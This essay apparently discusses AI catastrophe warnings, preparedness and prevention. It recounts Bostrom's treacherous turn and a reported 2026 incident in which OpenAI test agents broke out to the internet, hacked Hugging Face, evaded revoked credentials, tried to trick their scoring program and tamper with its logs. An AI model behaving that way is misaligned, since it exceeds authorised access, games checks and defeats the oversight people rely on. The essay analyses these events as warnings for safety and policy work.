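Parts of this argument are out of date. In 2017, a researcher who publicly worried about AGI risked looking foolish. Since then, the heads of leading AI companies have signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that several Anthropic researchers warned in a single week that rogue AI could destroy humanity. Fear of embarrassment can no longer be the main obstacle. But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disagreeing about how close the danger is.

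Another reader suggests that governments and companies could choose a trigger for action in advance and rehearse their response, since people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. The trigger might be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would know what it meant.

### Would a dangerous AI hide its aims?

Yudkowsky's essay is about whether people would see AGI coming. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a separate argument that a dangerous AI would deliberately hide the danger. It would behave well while it was weak, because people would shut down or retrain a system that misbehaved, and would act on its harmful aims only when nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this change in behavior a "treacherous turn".

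If he is right, developers can learn very little from good behaviour. Suppose they think a new AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, that a misaligned AI would have a 10% chance of misbehaving in each test, and that an aligned AI would always pass. A misaligned AI would pass all 20 tests in a set only about 12% of the time, so 20 passes should lower the developers' estimate that the AI is misaligned from 50% to about 11%. But if a misaligned AI could recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the estimate should stay at 50% however many tests the AI passes.

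The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) raises the same practical problem. Most methods of detecting danger rely on tests before release and monitoring by the developer, and an AI may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Very fast progress would make concealment easier, because the AI would not have to keep it up for long. Such progress could also leave people no time to learn from an AI about as capable as themselves. Suppose an AI needs three abilities to match humans, and developers bring them to human level one at a time. By the time the last ability reaches that level, the other two may be far beyond it, so the first AI to match people at everything could already be superhuman at most things.

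Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares also expect safety methods that work on weak AIs to fail on the first AI able to kill everyone. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they don't explain why AI would jump from systems that people can study safely to one that they can't stop. If progress came in smaller steps, people could learn from each system before building the next.

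It would also be hard for an AI to learn to hide its aims without anyone noticing. It would have to understand that people were watching, know which of its aims they would object to, and hide them in a huge number of conversations. An AI that could do only some of this would probably give itself away. Developers who caught one such AI would have good reason to suspect its successors.

Kraus thinks disruptions such as job losses, deepfake scams and bioterrorism could easily come before superintelligence. These might frighten people into regulating AI. But scams would reveal almost nothing about whether a particular AI was hiding its aims, so the most useful warning would be an AI that tried something dangerous and failed.

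### What did OpenAI's staff see?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that can carry out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit weaknesses in software and had switched off some safeguards to measure it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on those 198 and instead looked for the answers elsewhere. They left one another messages in a shared software service, used flaws in it to reach the internet, and got into Hugging Face with the help of login details they found exposed online.

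The table combines the dates in the two accounts.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another, then reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
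| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, blocked some of the agents' routes and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to investigate, and on 20 July they linked the agents to Hugging Face |

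OpenAI made that link nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, 23 days after the June alert, and about eight weeks after one of its teams first noticed the agents' messages. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company accepts some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

People saw warning signs but didn't know how they fitted together. The leaders who dealt with the failure on 5 July didn't realise that the agents had built a message board, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen one in use. The leaders treated the problem as a security breach and revoked the agents' login details, but the agents found another way to communicate within days.

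OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the system might still miss a different kind of attack.

Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI began stopping runs of the test on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was stopped. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI took ten days to find and stop them all, even though they were its own models. If a rogue AI doubled the number of computers it ran on each day, it would be running on 1,024 times as many after ten days.

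### Would a superintelligence leave similar clues?

The Hugging Face attack supports the view that weaker AIs will fail visibly first. The agents crashed the service they depended on, got in one another's way and wrote down much of what they were doing. Most also kept attacking Hugging Face when they already had the required answer, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had found it.

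Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all this, since they expect weaker AI to cause lesser disasters. These agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to take over the world. An AI that understood how people monitored it might not write down its plans, or might write something harmless instead.

Some of the agents' behaviour was a small step in that direction. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats and tried to tamper with its logs. Fooling a scoring program is much easier than hiding a plan from people who are looking for it, but both require some of the same skills.

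The number of agents made discovery more likely. About 1,200 of them used the message board. Some called the activity unethical and refused to join in, and a few acted to stop others from transferring private data. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one in 1,000 chance of revealing a plan to humans, the chance that at least one did so would be about 70%. If each had a one in 100,000 chance, it would be about 1%. Copies of a single superintelligence might also all make the same decision, in which case more copies would hardly increase the chance of a leak.

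People learn only about the failures they detect, so even many clumsy incidents could not prove that no AI had hidden its aims. The attack shows that the developer of a dangerous AI can miss clear evidence for weeks, even when the AI makes little effort to hide it from people.

### Who decides what a warning means?

In its public summary, OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. In its technical report, it attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and agents that persuaded one another to go further. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they suggest different responses. A company would respond to a rare accident by fixing the particular faults, but it might respond to a general warning by slowing down its work on more capable systems.

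In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and adds that it "might be the last one we get".

Governments have no agreed way to settle such a disagreement. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" already appears in a California bill and a European code of practice, although policymakers have no shared understanding of what it means.

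The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades problems with AI on a scale. At level 2, problems are sporadic in everyday use, and at level 3 they follow a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm, evidence of strategic concealment, and three or more warning signs in a single case. At level 5, people have lost control and their attempts to correct the problem fail.

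The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It caused real harm, and tampering with logs looks like concealment, both of which suggest level 4. But it happened during a test, and level 4 also refers to widespread incidents in systems already in use. A government that had promised to act at level 4 could therefore find good reasons to wait.

Independent investigators could help, if companies gave them enough access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the attack with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the messages in May,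 the alert in June and the failure on 4 July, so most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader inquiry into whether agents had deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training had encouraged their behavior. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, but narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. Even those might come too late in a fast-moving emergency.

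### Did the warning lead to action?

OpenAI did act, even though this slowed its own work. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, though some other research was slowly resuming.

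OpenAI also changed its rules for handling alerts. In the most serious cases, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test had continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule is probably the closest thing to a fire alarm in OpenAI's response, because it settles in advance what staff should do when they are unsure.

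OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. This could make future models safer. But if training penalises only the misbehaviour people detect, it could instead teach a model to avoid detection, and people observing the model might be unable to tell which had happened.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. This is better evidence of caution than a pause after an attack, because the company acted before the public could use the model.

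Government action has been weaker. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published on U.S. Rep. Lieu's website, calls for a way to shut down dangerous AI systems. At the end of September, the Associated Press reported, leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company under pressure from a competitor could ignore it.

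RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes an early 2025 study in which 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The experts became more sceptical as the study went on, and the findings suggest that comprehensive federal action is unlikely in the near term. They answered before the events of 2026, but a voluntary accord gives little reason to think they were wrong.

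Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", but Kraus considers this far too sweeping. The response to the Hugging Face attack offers some support for both views. A company gave up months of planned work after an incident in which nobody is reported to have been hurt. However, the attack was unusually easy to act on once people understood it, because OpenAI owned the agents, could switch them off and had its reputation to protect. A warning from an AI that nobody owned, or that several governments relied on, would be much harder to act on.

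### What could governments do in an emergency?

If a rogue AI began attacking computers around the world, governments might not know at first that an AI was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as senior officials advising the American president during a global cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. By then the agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and harming economies and armed forces. The players needed to know who was responsible before they could decide how to treat other countries. In a real crisis, a government that guessed wrong might retaliate against a country that was also under attack.

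*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do by itself, quickly and on a global scale. It assumes the AI has spread or is about to spread across the world, can run without human help and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the American government.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. The United States could instead try to shut down the internet. It might also release software that uses up the computing power the AI needs, or that finds and deletes copies of the AI.

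| Option | What it would do to the AI | Main cost to people | Vermeer's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses | Damage its computers and power supply | Loss of electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings may shield the computers, and the AI might recover first |
| Internet shutdown | Slow its spread and make coordination harder | Severe disruption to essential services | The AI could find other routes, and existing copies would remain |
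| Software that uses up computing power | Leave it with too few resources | The software might be hard to remove afterwards | A capable AI might adapt and wipe it out |
| AI that hunts and deletes copies | Remove it from infected computers | The hunter could escape control too | Limits that keep the hunter safe could make it too weak |

Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take about 150 explosions for the pulses to strongly affect even a tenth of the Earth's land. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulses could also hurt people more than the AI, because people would need electricity and communications to organise their defence.

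Shutting down the internet would be very difficult because it has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove its copies without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer thinks that software designed to fight the AI is more likely to work than the alternatives, but still highly speculative. Its designers would have the advantage of being able to give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could. But an AI independent enough to defeat a rogue superintelligence might be just as hard to control.

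He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. His pessimism applies to a very late stage. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which could work well if an AI was still in one place. He also didn't consider ways to deter or persuade the AI. A warning would be valuable largely because it might let people use the local measures before they needed the global ones.

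Even local measures need preparation. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend agreed criteria for detection, regular exercises at AI companies, and protection for employees who report dangers. Governments should also consider requiring companies to report serious incidents. These steps are far less disruptive than losing the internet, and several of them would have helped with the signals that OpenAI missed.

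Gruetzemacher (2026) adds that emergency plans should cover resilience as well as response. A country could prepare its infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage while specialists tried to contain the AI. For instance, a government could decide on a shutdown more easily if hospitals could work without the internet.

China has started to plan for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI in September 2025. Officials might at least learn from such plans whom to call, but the plans don't show that anyone could stop a superintelligence.

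Companies are developing their own ways to stop an AI system in an emergency, but Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### What could a household do with an hour, a week or a year?

A household would probably hear about the danger after companies and governments did. Hugging Face told the public about the July break-in three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days after that.

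With an hour's notice, a family could gather in one place, charge its phones and batteries, collect any medicines, and write down the numbers and addresses it might need if the phones failed. It could also fill clean containers with drinking water while the taps still worked. At three litres per person per day, 150 litres would last four people about 12 days. If the danger was a disease, the family could stay indoors and turn visitors away. These steps would help in a power cut, a cyberattack or the first days of a pandemic.

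In a week, a family could buy food for a month or two, renew prescriptions, withdraw some cash and find a way to keep one room warm without mains power. They might also go to stay with relatives who had a well or a wood stove. But after a public warning, everyone else would be going to the same shops and petrol stations. A family that had already stored the basics could use the week for things that money can't buy quickly, such as an agreement with neighbours to share tools and care for anyone who was ill.

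With a year's warning, people could make changes that a week wouldn't allow, such as moving to a place with its own water and food, learning to grow crops and repair equipment, or setting up the kind of filtered shelter described earlier. The right choice would depend on which disaster they expected.

None of this would protect a family for long from a superintelligence that had taken over and meant to kill everyone. A year's notice of that danger would still be valuable, because people could use the time to try to stop anyone from building or releasing the machine. They could vote, strike, or press their representatives for a binding law, and employees of AI companies could report what they knew.

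## Is preparing worthwhile if the worst case cannot be survived?

Preparation can help only in disasters that people can survive, so its value depends on how much of the total danger comes from those disasters.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover in which half of all people die, about the share Greenblatt expects, and a 5% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 20% of people. Suppose also that the two never happen together. The takeover gives each person a 5% risk of death (0.10 × 0.50) and the pandemic adds 1% (0.05 × 0.20), for a total of 6%.

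A family then buys a shelter. They reach it in time in 30% of pandemics, and when they do, it prevents 60% of the deaths they would otherwise suffer. Since 0.30 × 0.60 is 0.18, their risk of dying in a pandemic falls by 18%, from 1% to 0.82%. In a takeover the shelter prevents only 2% of deaths, so that risk falls from 5% to 4.9%. The family's total risk is now 5.72%.

Alternatively, suppose safety research or an agreement between governments lowers the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9%. The risk from a takeover falls to 4.5%, and the total risk to 5.5%. Everyone benefits, including people who have never heard of the research or the agreement.

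Prevention does better in this example, but the ranking can change with the assumptions. The table shows how many percentage points each approach takes off a person's risk of death, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Shelter (owners only) | Prevention (everyone) | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.28 | 0.50 | Prevention |
| The takeover kills everyone, even in shelters | 0.18 | 1.00 | Prevention |
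| The family reaches the shelter in 70% of pandemics | 0.52 | 0.50 | Shelter, barely |
| The pandemic kills 50% of people | 0.55 | 0.50 | Shelter |
| The chance of a pandemic is 15% | 0.64 | 0.50 | Shelter |
| Prevention lowers the chance of a takeover only to 9.5% | 0.28 | 0.25 | Shelter, barely |
| The chance of a takeover is 2%, and prevention lowers it to 1.8% | 0.20 | 0.10 | Shelter |

If *S* is a person's risk of dying in the pandemic and *U* is their risk of dying in the takeover, the shelter removes 0.18*S* + 0.02*U* and prevention removes 0.10*U*. The shelter is better for its owner when *S* is more than about 0.44 times *U*, that is, when the pandemic makes up more than about 31% of the total risk. In the original example it makes up 17%. Someone who fears engineered diseases but thinks takeovers are far-fetched could sensibly buy a shelter, while someone with the opposite beliefs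 would gain little from one.

### Whose risk is it?

One flaw in this comparison is that a family can buy a shelter but cannot lower the chance of a takeover by a whole percentage point. To benefit as much as it would from a shelter, a family would have to lower that chance by 0.56 percentage points through its own efforts, which almost no family could do. People who care only about their own household therefore have a reason to buy shelters and leave prevention to others, even if having everyone work on prevention would make them all safer.

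The answer changes if the family also cares about strangers. For four people, the shelter saves an expected 0.011 lives (4 × 0.0028). A takeover that kills half of humanity kills 4.1 billion people, so an action that lowered its chance by about one part in 370 billion would save as many lives in expectation. Nobody can measure whether a letter to a politician achieves that much. But the required reduction is tiny, and a person with unusual influence, such as an AI company employee who reports a dangerous practice, might easily exceed it.

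Even if shelters worked as well for eight billion people as for one family, sheltering everyone would save an expected 23 million lives, fewer than the 41 million saved by the one-point cut in the chance of a takeover. Shelters for about two billion families would cost about $20 trillion at $10,000 each, the most that Henry expects to pay for his tent.

A household can both prepare for a catastrophe and help prevent one. Stored water and a few weeks' food are cheap, and they also help in storms and power cuts. The choice becomes harder when preparation takes money or years that someone could have spent on prevention.

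### Is resilience meaningless if humanity dies out?

David Krueger, a co-author of the ARCHES paper on prepotent AI, thinks people are preparing for the wrong thing. For its 2026 report *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Elon University collected more than 200 essays on how individuals and societies could become more resilient as AI spreads. Krueger (2026) replied that the university's questions seemed to assume humans would still exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless people change course, and thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. All other efforts at resilience, he writes, "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and thinks other measures could reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

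Krueger's remark is literally true only of futures in which everyone dies. If the chance of that is 60%, preparations that would help in the other futures keep 40% of their value. Even in futures where everyone eventually dies, they might help for a time, since a pandemic could come years before a takeover. The remark is stronger as advice about priorities. Someone who shares his estimates should put most of their effort into prevention, because most of the risk comes from catastrophes that no one would survive.

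In Scientific American, Vermeer, who led the RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone, instead recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, and watching more closely for new pandemics. These measures would reduce the danger from both AI and other causes. He also thinks that even people who doubt AI could cause extinction should support AI safety research, because the same work should prevent smaller, more certain harms.

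Each of these would take away something a hostile AI might use. Restrictions on greenhouse gases look especially valuable, because his team found deliberate warming the hardest threat to rule out. These measures would do much less against an AI that already ran the world's factories.

Vermeer rejects shutting AI down to be safe. He argues that this makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to keep developing AI, because in the example above a 10% chance of takeover gave every person a 5% risk of death, which many people would give up a great deal to avoid. His argument is much stronger if the chance is very small, and he thinks it would be immensely difficult for an AI to kill everyone. He and Krueger disagree mainly about how likely the unsurvivable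 disasters are, and neither suggests that private bunkers are the answer.

### Should a budget cover every layer of defence?

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response stops it from growing into a severe global one. Resilience lowers the chance that a severe global catastrophe kills everyone. By these definitions, Vermeer's list contains little resilience, because a smaller nuclear arsenal is mostly prevention and pandemic surveillance is mostly response.

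A disaster causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers of defense: prevention, containment and survival. If there is a 10% chance that it starts, a 50% chance that people then fail to contain it, and a 25% chance that it then kills everyone, the total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 1.25%. Halving any one of these chances halves the total to 0.625%. The short article *Defense in depth* explains that the relative change in each number matters, not the absolute change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three layers.

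But the same relative reduction may be far harder to achieve in one layer than in another. Suppose a sudden takeover by a superintelligence would leave no survivors 99% of the time. Halving that would require refuges that saved humanity in about half of all takeovers, and nobody knows how to design them. Cutting it from 99% to 98% would reduce the total risk by only about 1%, the same as cutting a 10% chance of a takeover to 9.9%. For an engineered pandemic, the forecasts described earlier suggest that perhaps one catastrophe in a hundred would end in extinction, and a few well-run refuges might halve that.

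Splitting the budget is therefore much better advice for the whole range of threats than for an AI takeover alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the greatest risk of extinction comes from dangers that people are unlikely to prevent, contain or outlast. If resilience is close to useless against a superintelligence, people have to rely on prevention and containment, and the emergency options for stopping a rogue AI that has already spread look unreliable.

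Prevention saves the billions who would die in the catastrophe, while resilience against extinction may save only a few hundred people and their descendants. A government that cares mainly about its living citizens should therefore favour prevention more than one that cares mainly about the survival of the species.

### What about dangers nobody has foreseen?

The worked example includes only disasters that someone has thought of. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, discusses the others, which he calls "black swan extinction events". The usual way to make a decision is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and choose the action with the best average result. This method can't account for an outcome that isn't on the list.

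Jebari draws on the practice of engineers, who expect complicated systems to fail in ways they haven't predicted. They use safety factors, such as allowing only 50 or even 10 tonnes on a bridge that should hold 100. They also use safety barriers, each of which should stop a failure by itself. A medieval castle, for example, had a moat, then high walls, then soldiers with boiling oil. The barriers should be as different from one another as possible, to guard against common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several barriers.

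He proposes underground refuges to guard against extinction. Each would house about 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40, and have a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and provisions for decades. The refuges would always be occupied, with residents spending several weeks in quarantine before a stay of about a year. The government would choose most residents at random, as American courts choose juries. To stop anyone from rushing out to look for relatives, the doors might lock for a time after a warning sign such as a crash in world stock markets.

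Jebari compares the cost of a refuge with that of an Ohio-class submarine, about $2 billion. Even if a refuge cost ten times as much, it would be far cheaper than a colony of 80 people on the Moon, which he roughly estimates at $700 billion plus $150 billion a year. The refuge estimate is very loose because the submarine carries a similar number of people but can't feed them for decades.

Such a refuge would barely change anyone's risk of death. With eight billion people in the world, a person's chance of being inside when disaster struck would be about one in 55 million. Its purpose is to keep the species going, so its value has to come from lowering the chance of extinction.

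Suppose, again for illustration, that 25% of takeovers and 1% of pandemics would end in extinction. If the chance of a takeover is 10% and the chance of a pandemic is 5%, as before, takeovers add 2.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction and pandemics add 0.05. Refuges that halved the risk from pandemics would lower the total by 0.025 points. Cutting the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9% would lower it by 0.25 points, ten times as much. To match that, the refuges would also have to save humanity in about 9% of the takeovers that would otherwise leave no survivors.

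This calculation leaves out the dangers Jebari has in mind. He gives a good reason to build a few refuges, since $20 billion is a modest sum for protection against several kinds of unknown disaster. His argument is harder to apply to a superintelligence, which could look for a weakness that all his barriers share. He doesn't discuss AI, and his refuges would depend on a secret location and a door that locks from the inside.

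### Do private refuges make their owners less careful?

People tend to take less care when they are protected from the consequences, which economists call "moral hazard." A driver with full insurance might park on a street where car theft is common. Similarly, a billionaire with a bunker might worry less about the disaster it is meant to protect against, and billionaires have more influence than most people over how companies build AI.

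In the worked example, a shelter that worked as described would hardly weaken its owner's interest in preventing a takeover. Cutting the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9% lowers a person's risk of death by 0.50 percentage points without a shelter and 0.49 with one, because the shelter averts only 2% of takeover deaths. Overconfidence in the shelter would weaken that interest far more. An owner who wrongly believed that it averted 90% of these deaths would think the same cut lowered their risk by only 0.05 points, about a tenth of the real benefit. If no one can escape a takeover, telling wealthy people so might do more for prevention than criticising them for buying bunkers.

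Not everyone fits the suspicion that having a refuge makes people do less to prevent a catastrophe. Henry plans a shelter for his family and works at an AI safety laboratory. Musk hoped that Mars could be a refuge from AI, and also invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on its work. More worried people may both buy bunkers and do more about prevention, so comparing bunker owners with their neighbours would reveal little about how owning a bunker changes behaviour. A better test would track how the same people voted, donated or ran their companies before and after buying a bunker.

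Owners who withdraw to a refuge could weaken prevention even if their beliefs stayed the same. An engineer who resigns and moves to a remote farm can no longer object when an employer neglects safety. Jebari's scheme largely avoids both problems. It would choose occupants by lottery, so no politician or executive could count on a place, and each occupant would return to work after about a year.

### Would builders who share everyone's fate be careful?

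If nobody can escape a superintelligence that goes wrong, the people who build it would die with everyone else. This gives them a reason to be careful, which is some comfort, though less than it first appears. The owner of a polluting factory may lack that reason because they can live upwind.

Builders who think only of themselves will weigh their own deaths against the fame, wealth or long life they hope to gain. Some might accept a 10% risk, just as some climbers accept a high risk of dying on a mountain, but the builders would also be endangering eight billion other people. Sharing everyone's fate doesn't make selfish builders careful enough, because they still count only their own lives.

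Competition can cancel even that. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that its next system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that if the company stops, there is a 90% chance that a rival will build an equally dangerous one. Stopping would give up the profits and lower the risk only from 10% to 9%. If the rival's system had a 12% chance of killing everyone, stopping would raise the risk to 10.8%, and fear of death would become a reason to continue. The head of every company could reason this way, each convinced that the others are more reckless. They can't all be right, and they would all be safer if they stopped together.

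Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "commons risk" for a danger that many people knowingly create because they fail to coordinate. The term doesn't fit advanced AI perfectly, because they have in mind roughly a million people or more, and far fewer could build a superintelligence. In 2020 they gave advanced AI as a possible example of an "unseen" risk, which a small group creates without realising the harm it could do. That description is hard to defend now that the heads of leading AI companies have signed a statement about extinction. A disaster at one company would be closer to what they call an accident, which people know could happen but don't intend. The pressure to carry on despite the danger still looks like a commons problem, and their remedy for such problems is cooperation through national or international institutions.

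Fear of punishment usually encourages care, but it would do little to prevent extinction. No court would be left to hear a claim, so a company has no legal reason to treat everyone's death as worse than its own bankruptcy. Laws can still punish the smaller failures that come first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that the prospect of blame can also lead people to hide a danger, which makes it worse. A law that punished concealment more heavily than the original mistake would give companies a reason to report incidents while people could still learn from them.

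### If doom seems certain, why do anything?

A person who expects a catastrophe might campaign to stop it or might give up. In terms of expected lives, a high risk is no reason to give up, because lowering the chance of a takeover from 90% to 89% saves as many people as lowering it from 10% to 9%. Giving up makes sense only for someone who believes that no one can change the outcome.

The wording of a warning therefore matters. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a conditional claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can still choose not to build it. Krueger likewise says the outcome "is not guaranteed" and names one thing governments should do. Readers who accept either view still have something to work for. But people who repeat the frightening part of a warning without its condition are telling readers that superintelligence is certain to arrive and kill everyone, which leaves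 them nothing to do.

This is a point about logic, and readers don't always respond logically. Some might act out of fear even when they see little hope, while others might stop listening to a message that frightens them. An experiment could test this by giving similar groups the same facts but telling one group that extinction is inevitable and the other that it is avoidable. Researchers would need to check months later who had joined a campaign or contacted a politician, because saying you intend to act takes much less effort than acting.

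Belief in near-certain doom can also narrow what people are willing to support. Someone who thinks only a worldwide ban would make the risk acceptable may see security rules, incident reports and safety research as distractions. But if a ban has, say, a 20% chance of succeeding, people will have only those measures to rely on in the other 80% of cases. The measures may also help a ban succeed, since governments would need ways to detect anyone who broke it.

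It can also change private decisions. The title of the Chinese blog post that describes Henry's tent translates roughly as "They've stopped paying social security and are planning to spend all their savings". That could be sensible for someone who was almost sure they would die within a few years. At the 6% risk in the worked example, though, they would have a 94% chance of surviving these disasters and needing the money. Even someone who put the chance of death at 50% would be accepting a 50% chance of surviving without savings for old age.
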